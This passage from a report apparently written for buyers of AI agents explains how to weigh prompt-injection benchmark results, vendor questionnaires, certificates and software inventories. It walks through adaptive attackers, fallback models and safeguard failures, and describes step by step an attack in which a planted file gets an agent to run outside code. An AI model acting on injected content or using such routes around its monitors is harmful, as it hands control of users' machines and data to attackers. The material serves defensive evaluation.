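Gray Swan built its benchmark from such attacks, working with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and model developers. The version in the September card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. This selection makes the benchmark harder than the competition. Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time in the competition but 4.7% on single attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

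The benchmark is still a static test, which replays a fixed set of known attacks. "Within 15 attempts" means 15 attacks from that set, not 15 attempts by someone learning from each failure. Contestants wrote the attacks for particular models, and those models tend to score worse than ones that were not in the competition. Anthropic therefore leaves the targeted models out of its September comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but every model in it faces attacks written for other models, whereas a criminal who wants to hijack a particular product will write attacks for that product.

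The strongest evidence against relying on static tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special wording around outside text, extra training and filters meant to detect attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence using automated search, reinforcement learning (in which software learns from its successes and failures) and human contestants. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

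The researchers gave their attackers more time and information than an ordinary criminal would have, and many of the defences were academic prototypes, so the results can't be used to predict how a 2026 product will perform. But the study shows that a defence can stop nearly all known attacks and still offer almost no protection against a skilled attacker. Anthropic cites the study in both of its cards and warns that static benchmarks can give "a false sense of security".

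CAISI found the same pattern in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that the CaMeL researchers also used. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but the best of the new attacks that testers wrote for this agent succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

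### Two figures from the Fable 5.1 card

Anthropic reported a success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts for Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark, the best of any model in its comparison. A few pages later, the card has a 56.87% success rate for attacks on the same model. Here is how the two tests differ:

| Question | The 1.0% figure | The 56.87% figure |
|---|---|---|
| What does it count? | The average chance of at least one success on a scenario | The share of all attempts that succeeded |
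| How many attempts? | 15 per scenario | 200 per scenario |
| Where did the attacks come from? | A fixed set from public competitions | Software trained on the test scenarios |
| Which kind of work? | Coding, tools and screen control | Coding only |
| Which safeguards were on? | Filters for dangerous requests, but none specifically for injection | The same |
| Who ran it? | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |

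The comparison is starker when both figures are per attempt, because the first then falls to 0.1%.

The second test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan lets Shade practise on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against the newer ones. For the September card, Anthropic used an older version of Shade and a stronger one, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. It also ran both with and without its "probes", a safeguard that scans material from outside for injected instructions before the model acts on it. These are the success rates per attempt for models with "thinking" on, meaning that they wrote out their reasoning before acting:

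| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The stronger attacker changes the models' ranking as well as their rates. Without probes, Opus 5 is second best against the older attacker and worst against the stronger one. Fable 5.1 looks much weaker than Sonnet 5 in the first three columns but is the best model in the fourth. The older attacker's results alone would have given a buyer good reason to prefer Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker's results favor Fable 5.1.

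Probes cut attack success rates substantially for most models, but even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. A real attacker usually does not know the details of the target's system, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. This objection is fair for a system that the buyer built and watches closely, but weaker for a commercial product, because an attacker can practise on it through a subscription. The kind of attacker behind the 56.87% figure is therefore plausible for a buyer of a commercial product, though the figure is not a forecast for either buyer.

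### The model that actually answered

All the successful attacks in the stronger test on Fable 5.1 came through a different model. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for requests related to cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, which for cyber-related requests is Claude Opus 4.8.

In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. The total attack success rate was 56.87%, so nearly nine in ten of the attacks Opus 4.8 handled worked. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack in them succeeded. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests and failed 9.77% of the time, while Fable 5.1 answered only 369 itself and again had no failures.

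The classifier diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and these may have included the most effective injections. Shade had also been run against earlier Claude models, which may have made it better suited to attacking Opus 4.8. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 is almost immune or that the fallback is the whole problem. To find out how well Fable 5.1 resists these attacks, Gray Swan would have to send all of them to Fable 5.1 with the fallback turned off. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on.

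The combined rate matters more to a buyer, because the buyer gets the combined system. But a buyer cannot tell from the card how often its own work would trigger a fallback. On the Gray Swan benchmark, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back, compared with under 10% of runs in tool use and screen control. Fallbacks did not raise the attack success rate on that benchmark, which was 0.06% for the fallback model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. In a separate web browsing test, only 16% of attempts fell back, but they accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

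A company that writes security software could therefore get Opus 4.8 much of the time, while a company that processes invoices might rarely see it. Their exposure to injection would differ even though they bought the same model. Anthropic also sells the model to approved customers as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, but it ran its injection tests on Fable. Mythos customers would probably have fewer fallbacks, so the combined rates may not apply to them.

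Outside testers cannot easily tell when a system has fallen back to another model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers of the earlier Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were getting that model or a lesser one. Its fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, was 100%. A score published under the name Fable 5 could therefore have come entirely from another model.

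### Kinds of work and layers of safeguards

Developers often report separate results for coding, tool use, screen control and web browsing. A buyer should start with the results for the kind of work its product will do, since an average can hide large differences. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen.

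The kind of work that appears safest can change from one test to another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved screen control, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for screen control and 0.3% for coding. With Shade, however, 0.07% of attempts succeeded in screen control and 56.87% in coding. The two Shade tests used different attackers and scenarios, and the coding test had far more fallbacks. A buyer of a coding agent who looked only at the Gray Swan benchmark would conclude that coding was the safe use.

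Safeguards can matter even more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's July browsing test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

Safeguards are part of a product, so a buyer may not get the ones used in a test. Anthropic says it runs probes across many of its own products. A company that builds a product on the bare model should ask whether it gets the probes too, and use the results without probes until it has an answer. By contrast, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic office product, always runs the probes, so the browsing results without safeguards don't describe the version its customers use.

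Safeguards do not always help much. In the September screen-control test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at the same rate with and without probes. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic's later cards use 14 screen-control scenarios, and these percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the reduction may reflect a difference of only three scenarios.

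### Why figures from different cards seldom match

In July, Anthropic reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September it reported 4.8% for the same model. By then, Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Anthropic had begun to include fallbacks in the results, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 had become worse.

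The older Shade test shows a similar change. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, and attacks succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, which probably explains most of the increase. The September figure is more realistic for customers whose requests fall back to Opus 4.8.

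GPT-5.6 Sol has an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card. Both figures come from Gray Swan's benchmark, but OpenAI used the later and larger set of 1,810 attacks. Comparing Anthropic's 20.0% for Sol with OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra would therefore understate OpenAI's improvement, and comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Sol's 27.0% would overstate Anthropic's lead in July.

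Testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because the default setting had changed. This error came from a specialist outside tester, and only a later card corrected it. The reported screen-control rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September. Fallbacks may account for some of the difference, but a buyer who had turned thinking off to save money would have relied on the July figure, which is about a ninth of the September one.

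Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% are the closest to a fair comparison between the two companies. Gray Swan produced both figures in the same period with almost the same number of attacks. OpenAI tested with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its safeguards against injection, so this difference probably did not favour Anthropic, though the fallbacks complicate this. A gap this large suggests that Fable 5.1 resists these particular attacks better. It does not show which model would do better against an attacker like Shade, because OpenAI's card has no result for Shade.

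Developers also drop old benchmarks. Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and OpenAI dropped two of its injection tests for the same reason. Dropping such tests keeps the reported results informative, but a buyer can seldom follow one measure over several years. The safest comparison is between two models in the same column of the same table.

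### Google, Meta, Chinese developers and government tests

Some of the public figures for other developers' models come from their competitors. In Anthropic's July card, Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model from another developer, with attacks succeeding 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. In the September card, it was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, with most other rivals between 24% and 53%. The 8.5% that OpenAI reported for Astra would have ranked ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash, so which rival looks most robust depends on whose card a buyer reads. Anthropic chose which comparisons to publish, but invented results are unlikely because Gray Swan has other customers and a reputation to protect.

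*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how Google continually tests Gemini with automated attacks that adapt to its defences. It reports that defences that worked against fixed attacks could do much worse against adaptive ones. The paper is good evidence that Google tests for the right problem, but a buyer cannot infer Gemini 4's performance from results for an older Gemini.

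Anthropic's September comparison also includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, but Gray Swan did not test Qwen on screen control. Fable 5.1 did worst in that area, so Qwen's overall figure may leave out the hardest part of the test.

Governments have less reason to favour one developer, but they publish few results. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American models it tested. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details. The US government is openly competing with China over AI, which is a reason to look for confirmation, and all the models in the evaluation are now old. CAISI more recently helped to design the Gray Swan benchmark, but that does not make the benchmark a government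 evaluation of a model.

Published results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the card for Fable 5.1. The new model's card has its own section on injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A buyer choosing Fable 5.2 should use that section, and a buyer choosing GPT-6.2 Astra should not assume that the results for GPT-6 Astra still apply.

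A newer or more capable model is not always safer. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 and is less capable, yet it resisted injection better in Anthropic's coding and browsing tests. In the July browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against the much more powerful Mythos 5. For an agent that reads a lot of outside text and does simple work, the cheaper model could be the better purchase.

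### Whether the problem is nearly solved

The July results led to some optimistic claims. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browsing scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result a big deal. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, as writing that combining a robust model, probes and auto mode drops the success rate to "~0".

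In the same browsing test, without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Both figures come from one table, so changes in the test cannot explain the improvement. In September, auto mode again stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, this time in 110 scenarios. Anthropic also found that the attacks that succeeded without auto mode were all in low-severity scenarios.

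But the September card says the attacks in the browsing test came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models. The zero therefore reflects only attacks written for an older model. In coding, where Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker on the test scenarios, 18.21% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 even with probes on. That test did not include auto mode's second layer, so it does not directly contradict Cherny, but it shows how often the first layer can fail.

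*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code with auto mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then designed an attack on auto mode that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

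Rehberger built a website that looked like an archive of notebook records and asked the agent to summarise the page. The site returned an error to the agent's normal request, so the agent tried again with a command-line tool and received a ZIP file. It unpacked the file, refused to run the unknown program inside, and wrote a small script of its own to read the records. But it ran the script in the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had put a file with the same name as a standard software component. The script loaded that file, which ran Rehberger's code on the user's machine.

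The website never told the agent to do anything harmful. A probe that looks for injected instructions would have found little, and each of the agent's actions looked like a reasonable way to finish the user's task. Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable, since the agent never followed an attacker's instruction in the ordinary sense. The commissioned firm's 0.00% could be accurate for the attacks it tried, but a buyer hit by this one would still have lost control of the machine.

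Other researchers continue to find working attacks. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, warned that attackers can use injection to hijack agents that check outside software for security flaws, which exposes users to the risk they wanted to avoid. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, includes successful attacks on models from every major provider and on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from alarming results, just as a model developer benefits from reassuring ones. Still, a few working attacks are enough to disprove a claim that a model is immune, regardless of who finds them.

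"Nearly solved" is thus a reasonable description of how the best protected products handle known attacks in a browser, but not of how they handle attackers who can practise on the product. A buyer can use published results to reject a candidate that fails often against old, fixed attacks, because real attackers can easily copy those. Among candidates that pass, a difference between 1% and 2% should count for less than whether the developer has published results against an adaptive attacker. Publishing the 56.87% figure therefore counts in Anthropic's favour, since many buyers will be choosing between a developer that publishes such a figure and one that does not.

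## Using vendor questionnaires and certificates

System cards describe models, but most buyers are choosing a finished product with its own filters, permissions and connections. Buyers usually ask about these by sending the vendor a questionnaire. Vendors often return it with certificates from outside examiners, who may not have looked at prompt injection.

A standard questionnaire saves both sides work because a vendor can give every customer the same answers. But this also means the answers describe the product in general, not the mailboxes and accounts a particular buyer plans to connect.

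### What the standard questionnaires ask about injection

The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire, or SIG, covers supplier risk of every kind. Shared Assessments, a standards organisation, licenses it to buyers and software companies. The current edition is SIG 2026, and in March Shared Assessments (2026) launched a replacement for the Excel workbook with the same content. *Master the 2026 SIG*, from the licensee Mitratech, describes updates to 21 risk domains and a new focus on AI management systems, the policies, roles and reviews through which a company governs its use of AI. A vendor can govern its AI carefully and still sell an assistant that leaks data through an image link, so a buyer should search its licensed copy for "prompt injection" and add its own questions if it has too few on the subject.

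The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that writes security standards for cloud services, links its questionnaire to a catalogue of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. The current version has 247 controls and 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The questionnaire, *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (CSA, 2026), came out on 23 June and has a section where vendors justify their answers and supply evidence.

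Three of the controls directly address injection. AIS-05 covers security testing, AIS-09 covers checking and blocking hostile input, and AIS-15 calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". If David C of the NCSC is right, no current model can do that reliably. A vendor that answers "yes" to AIS-15 has probably only put labels around outside text.

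Buyers get little help in telling the difference. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises them to check these mechanisms "through audits or documentation requests". A document can confirm that the labels exist, but not how often they fail. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* goes further, advising auditors to try to get past the separation with real attacks, such as putting instructions in data fields or manipulating the text's encoding. But the AIS-15 steps specify neither a number of attempts nor an acceptable failure rate, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

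Universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). It is now at version 4.1.6, according to *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education. Of the toolkit's 321 questions, 32 concern AI, and vendors see those only if they report AI features in use or planned within 12 months, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025). A vendor that unexpectedly adds an assistant may therefore have a complete, recent HECVAT on file with no AI answers.

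HECVAT Pro, an independent guide to the toolkit, paraphrases the questions and lists their default weights. The question closest to injection, covered in *User Input Validation for AI Systems*, is how the vendor checks what users type or upload, and it has a weight of 5 out of 10. Taken literally, it misses EchoLeak, because the victim neither typed nor uploaded the attacker's email. Two questions about restrictions have the full weight of 10: whether the model starts with minimal permissions (*Default AI Permission Restrictions*) and whether one request can set off a chain of tools (*Limiting Multiple LLM Plugin Calls*). These weights fit the case for settling restrictions before comparing robustness, and a university that changes them should be slow to reverse that order.

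Banks can use the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial companies share information about cyber threats. Contributors included staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard. The buyer scores the planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, including confidential data and business integration, and the highest score determines which of three sets of questions the vendor receives. The guide never mentions prompt injection. Its seven categories of vendor questions include information security and the vendor's own suppliers, and the questions are in an accompanying workbook.

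By default, only the longest set includes questions on logs, security configuration and how the vendor manages changes. A buyer of an email agent needs all of those questions even if it scored the product as moderate risk, and the workbook lets buyers move questions between sets. FS-ISAC gives no risk rating at the end because banks differ in size and in how much risk they accept, so the buyer has to decide what the answers mean.

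An older sample questionnaire, in *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* (Schwenger, 2024), comes closer to the right question with a line on "susceptibility to adversarial attacks or prompt injections". It requests documentation for many of the neighbouring questions but not for this one, so a vendor could answer "low" without giving any evidence.

### What certificates examine

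The certificate buyers see most often is SOC 2, which is strictly a report. An accounting firm examines whether a company has suitable controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The auditor samples evidence such as access records. If the company lists an annual penetration test among its controls, the auditor checks that the test took place but does not attack the product. A SOC 2 report can exclude the company's suppliers, such as the model developer, so a buyer should look for the developer's name in the scope section.

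A SOC 2 report is good evidence of some controls. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) includes a sample answer that cites a Type II report to support statements about encryption and staff access. These controls do little to prevent prompt injection, because the product itself decrypts the data and has legitimate access to it.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. An accredited certification body checks whether the company has assessed its AI risks, assigned responsibility for them and reviewed its own performance. Bregkou describes it as a set of requirements and high-level objectives for governance. A company could identify prompt injection as a risk, accept much of that risk, document the decision and still pass.

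According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company earned the first version of the Level 2 designation by holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, completing the alliance's AI questionnaire and having a scoring tool assess the quality of its answers. A company may answer "YES" for a control that has minor gaps if it documents them with a repair plan and target dates. A buyer should therefore read the notes on AIS-05, AIS-09 and AIS-15 in the company's completed questionnaire.

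AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It covers security, safety and reliability, and certification includes adversarial tests of the agent as well as a review of documents. It leaves ordinary IT security to SOC 2 and ISO standards. Bregkou compared the version from the second quarter of 2026 with CSA's matrix and found no counterpart for 104 of the 247 controls. AIUC-1 leaves out 97 of those on purpose, and AIS-15 is among the other seven. Bregkou works for CSA and has an interest in showing what its matrix adds. The missing AIS-15 counterpart may not matter much, because a certifier learns more by attacking an agent and counting the failures than by confirming that labels are present.

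| Certificate | Who examines the company | What they examine | Does anyone have to attack the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Accounting firm | Whether the company's controls exist and, in Type II, worked over a period | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Accredited certification body | How the company governs its AI | No |
| STAR for AI Level 2, first version | The ISO certifier, plus CSA's scoring tool | The ISO certificate and the company's own answers | No |
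| AIUC-1 | Outside auditor and testers | The agent's security, safety and reliability | Yes |

Other schemes mention prompt injection but don't make clear how much they test for it. HITRUST, whose certificates are common in American healthcare, lists prompt injection among the threats in its AI security specification. For any of these schemes, the buyer should ask which product the certificate covers, when the examination ended, and whether testers tried indirect injection. If they did, the report with the test counts is far more useful than the certificate.

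### How well answers and ratings predict breaches

Security ratings are the main alternative to asking the vendor. Rating companies scan a supplier from outside and score what they find. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known academic test of this idea. The researchers collected 258 features of organisations' networks that anyone could measure from outside, such as misconfigured servers and spam coming from the network. They trained and tested a classifier against more than 1,000 security incidents reported from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. The classifier flagged 90% of the organisations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of those that had none.

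That accuracy is impressive, but the classifier would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 suppliers have a breach in a given year. The classifier would flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980, so only about one in six flagged suppliers would have a breach. A buyer could reasonably use the score to decide which suppliers to question more closely, but not to reject one outright.

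*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to its security self-assessment with their insurance claims. Organisations that reported applying standard secure settings to their systems automatically were about six times less likely to have had an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, made a difference only when organisations used it everywhere that mattered, and even then they were only 1.4 times less likely to have had one. An insurer would have learned very little from a bare "yes" to "Do you use multi-factor authentication?"

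So questionnaire answers can be informative, at least when the question is precise. But these are correlations, and careful organisations probably do many other things well too. People also have a strong reason to answer an insurer truthfully, because they can lose their cover if an answer is false. A vendor trying to win a sale has less reason to be truthful. The nine defence contractors in Schoemaker's example, who attested to controls they lacked, are probably a better guide to what happens when nobody checks.

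Neither study covers prompt injection, and there is little reason to expect their results to carry over. A misconfigured mail server is a sign of general neglect, but EchoLeak affected Microsoft, which has one of the largest security teams in the world. An outside scan of Microsoft's network would not have shown how Copilot handled links.

The usual defence of questionnaires is that they put the vendor's statements in writing, which is useful even if the answers predict nothing. FS-ISAC treats the completed report as a "point-in-time due diligence record". If the vendor said in October that its agent could not contact outside servers, and an attacker got it to do so in December, the buyer has a dated statement to rely on, and a stronger one if the contract makes it a warranty. The question may also benefit the vendor, because someone there has to find out the answer before signing it.

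I think this defence is right about specific answers and wrong about general ones.

 

A vendor can truthfully say "We use input filtering" even if it only has one list of banned phrases, so no later event could show the claim to be false. More specific claims can be proved wrong, such as the number of failures on a named version or a list of permitted web addresses.

### Ten questions about injection

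General answers are also easy to produce. Wolfia's *How do you prevent prompt injection attacks in your AI features?* (2026) gives vendors a ready-made response to adapt, which covers layered defences, minimal permissions and adversarial testing. These are sensible measures for a product to have, but a vendor could send much the same response without having done any of the work.

The questions below call for answers that a vendor cannot easily copy. Some build on the University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, which the university's security staff use with its own developers. One of those questions, "What unauthorized actions are tested before each release?", works equally well for an outside vendor.

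| Question | Evidence to demand | Weak answer | Can the buyer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What text from outsiders can reach the model? | A diagram of every source, including attachments and shared files | "Only trusted sources" | Partly: plant a harmless instruction in each source |
| 2. What can the product read and do by default? | A list of permissions and tools, with default settings | "We follow least privilege" | Yes, with a test account |
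| 3. Which limits does ordinary code enforce? | The rule for each risky action, and a log of a blocked attempt | "We instruct the model not to" | Mostly: request a forbidden action |
| 4. How could data leave? | Every permitted destination for images, links, tools and code | "We encrypt all data" | Partly: traffic from the vendor's servers is hidden |
| 5. How do you label and filter outside text? | The filter's rates of missed attacks and false alarms | "The model knows the difference" | Only by its effects |
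| 6. What happened in your last injection test of this product? | A report with version, settings, attempts and successes per scenario | "We red-team regularly" | Partly: repeat a sample |
| 7. Who ran the test, and did they adapt their attacks? | The tester's name, instructions and time spent | "We use an industry benchmark" | Partly: speak to the tester |
| 8. Which models answer, and what do you retest when one changes? | Names, versions, fallback models and the last retest | "A leading model, always up to date" | Seldom |
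| 9. What would we see after an attack? | A sample log with the source text, tool calls and filter decisions | "We monitor around the clock" | Yes, during a trial |
| 10. What injection flaws have people reported to you? | Dates of each report, repair and customer notice | "No known incidents" | Partly: search public disclosures |

A buyer with time for only a few questions should start with 2, 3 and 4. They concern what a hijacked product could do, and the buyer can check much of what the vendor says in reply. Vendors are usually happiest to discuss question 5, but the buyer can verify less of that answer than of any other.

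Question 8 matters because answers go out of date quickly. Vendors complete HECVAT only once a year, according to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025), while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about two months. Purdue University gives an example of a strong answer on updates, in which the organisation stays on its current version until the new model passes the organisation's own validation test. Some hosted services do not allow this, so the buyer should check before signing.

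Vendors may refuse to publish details that would help attackers, which is reasonable for filter rules and unrepaired flaws but less so for totals and dates. If the buyer offers to sign a confidentiality agreement, the vendor's response usually shows whether secrecy was the real reason for the refusal.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose two vendors of email agents answer question 6. The first writes, "We use input filtering and red teaming." The second writes the following, which is invented:

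"An outside firm tested version 4.2 from 5 to 16 October 2026, with our standard filters on and a customer's default permissions. Testers hid instructions in emails and PDF attachments. They made 20 attempts at each of 30 scenarios and rewrote the attack after each failure. Of 600 attempts, 18 succeeded, across four scenarios. We then stopped the agent from loading outside images, which blocked the attacks in three of the four. In a retest on 2 November, five of 600 attempts succeeded, all in the remaining scenario, where the agent gives a false summary."

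The buyer gives one point for each fact that it needs in order to interpret the result:

| Fact | First vendor | Second vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | 0 | 1 |
| Safeguards and permissions during the test | 0 | 1 |
| Where testers planted the instructions | 0 | 1 |
| Whether testers adapted their attacks | 0 | 1 |
| Attempts and successes, by scenario | 0 | 1 |
| Who ran the test, and when | 0 | 1 |
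| Repairs and retest | 0 | 1 |
| Which models answered, including fallbacks | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The buyer can work out from the second answer that attacks succeeded in 3% of attempts and 13% of scenarios before the repair, and in 0.8% of attempts and 3% of scenarios after it. The buyer also knows that the remaining harm is false summaries, which may be tolerable in a tool that sorts meeting requests but not in one that summarises loan applications. The retest used the same scenarios, so the vendor knew what to repair, and new scenarios might reveal new failures. The buyer should ask which models answered during the tests and request the tester's report, since the whole answer could still be false.

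The points measure how much the vendor disclosed, not how safe the product is. The first vendor's agent might be better. But a buyer that deducts points for reported failures will prefer the first answer to the second, and will teach vendors to test less or withhold the results.

Purdue University's form is unusually helpful because it prints a weak and a strong answer beside each question, so vendors know what the university expects. The strong answer on safety testing describes staff who tried to trick a chatbot into revealing salary data. The chatbot failed two times out of ten, and the team changed the operator's instructions before release. This answer is far better than a general assurance, but it would score poorly here because the staff typed their attacks directly, so the test did not cover hostile documents, and because it does not mention a retest.

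Ten attempts are also too few. If the team had retested ten times and every attack had failed, the true attack success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten attacks in a row would fail about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally difficult, and they apply only to the kinds of attack tried.

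### When the vendor can only forward the developer's answers

When buyers ask about prompt injection, many application vendors forward the model developer's system card or security summary. Purdue University gives a similar response as an example of a weak answer: "We rely on the underlying model's built-in safety features".

A vendor can reasonably answer questions about the model's training and the developer's own tests by forwarding the developer's material. The buyer also needs the exact model name and version, to find the right system card, and confirmation of which of the developer's safeguards the vendor has turned on.

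The application vendor has to answer questions 1 to 4 itself, because they concern parts of the product that the developer does not control, such as the link filter that failed in EchoLeak. The vendor should also answer questions 9 and 10 about its own product.

CSA's materials help here because they have separate guidelines for model providers, application providers and customers. A buyer can ask the vendor to complete the application provider's part itself and attach the model developer's answers only for the rest. If three vendors forward the same document, the buyer should count it as one piece of evidence about one model.

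Sometimes the vendor cannot answer, perhaps because it is a reseller or a contractor built the product. The buyer can then ask to speak to whoever built it. If nobody can say what the product may read, do and contact, the buyer should assume it has the broadest permissions its accounts allow. The product may still be worth buying for work with no private data, or for a narrow task where the buyer controls the permissions. For an agent that reads outside email and can act on it, the missing answers are a good reason to choose another product.

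## What a bill of materials shows about injection risk

A vendor that struggles with a questionnaire may still be able to send a bill of materials, which is a structured, machine-readable inventory of the components of a software or AI system. Security teams use these inventories to find every product that contains a flawed component. An AI product's inventory can show which model the product runs on and which outside services it contacts, but not how often the model would follow instructions in a hostile email.

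### How matching works for ordinary software

Most commercial software includes components that the vendor did not write, and any of them can have security flaws. When somebody reports a flaw, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives it a unique number and publishes a record of the affected products and versions. EchoLeak's number is CVE-2025-32711.

Suppose a helpdesk product contains version 4.1 of an image library, and a researcher reports a flaw in every version before 4.2. The buyer's security software compares the report with its stored inventories and flags the helpdesk product, so the buyer doesn't have to ask 50 vendors whether they use the library. The vendor then releases an update with version 4.2, and the buyer installs it to remove the flaw. A vendor can also publish an advisory stating whether the flaw can be exploited in its product, so the buyer doesn't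 spend time on flaws that can't be.

The current baseline for these inventories is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published it on 29 July with 17 partner agencies to replace a 2021 version. Each entry should give the component's name, producer, version, licence, at least one standard identifier, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does. The inventory should also list the components inside other components, so that when a flaw is found in a component that isn't listed, a buyer can conclude that it does not affect the product.

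Vendors mostly write inventories in SPDX or CycloneDX, which are open standards that people and software can read. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format. A PDF could hold the same facts, but matching software may not be able to read it. SPDX and CycloneDX can also describe AI components, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) points to SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX's machine-learning inventory for this purpose.

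Matching a flaw to the products it affects can go wrong even for ordinary software. At a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make this hard. Olandt suggested adding package URLs, which are standard addresses for software components, to inventories.

### The G7 list for AI systems

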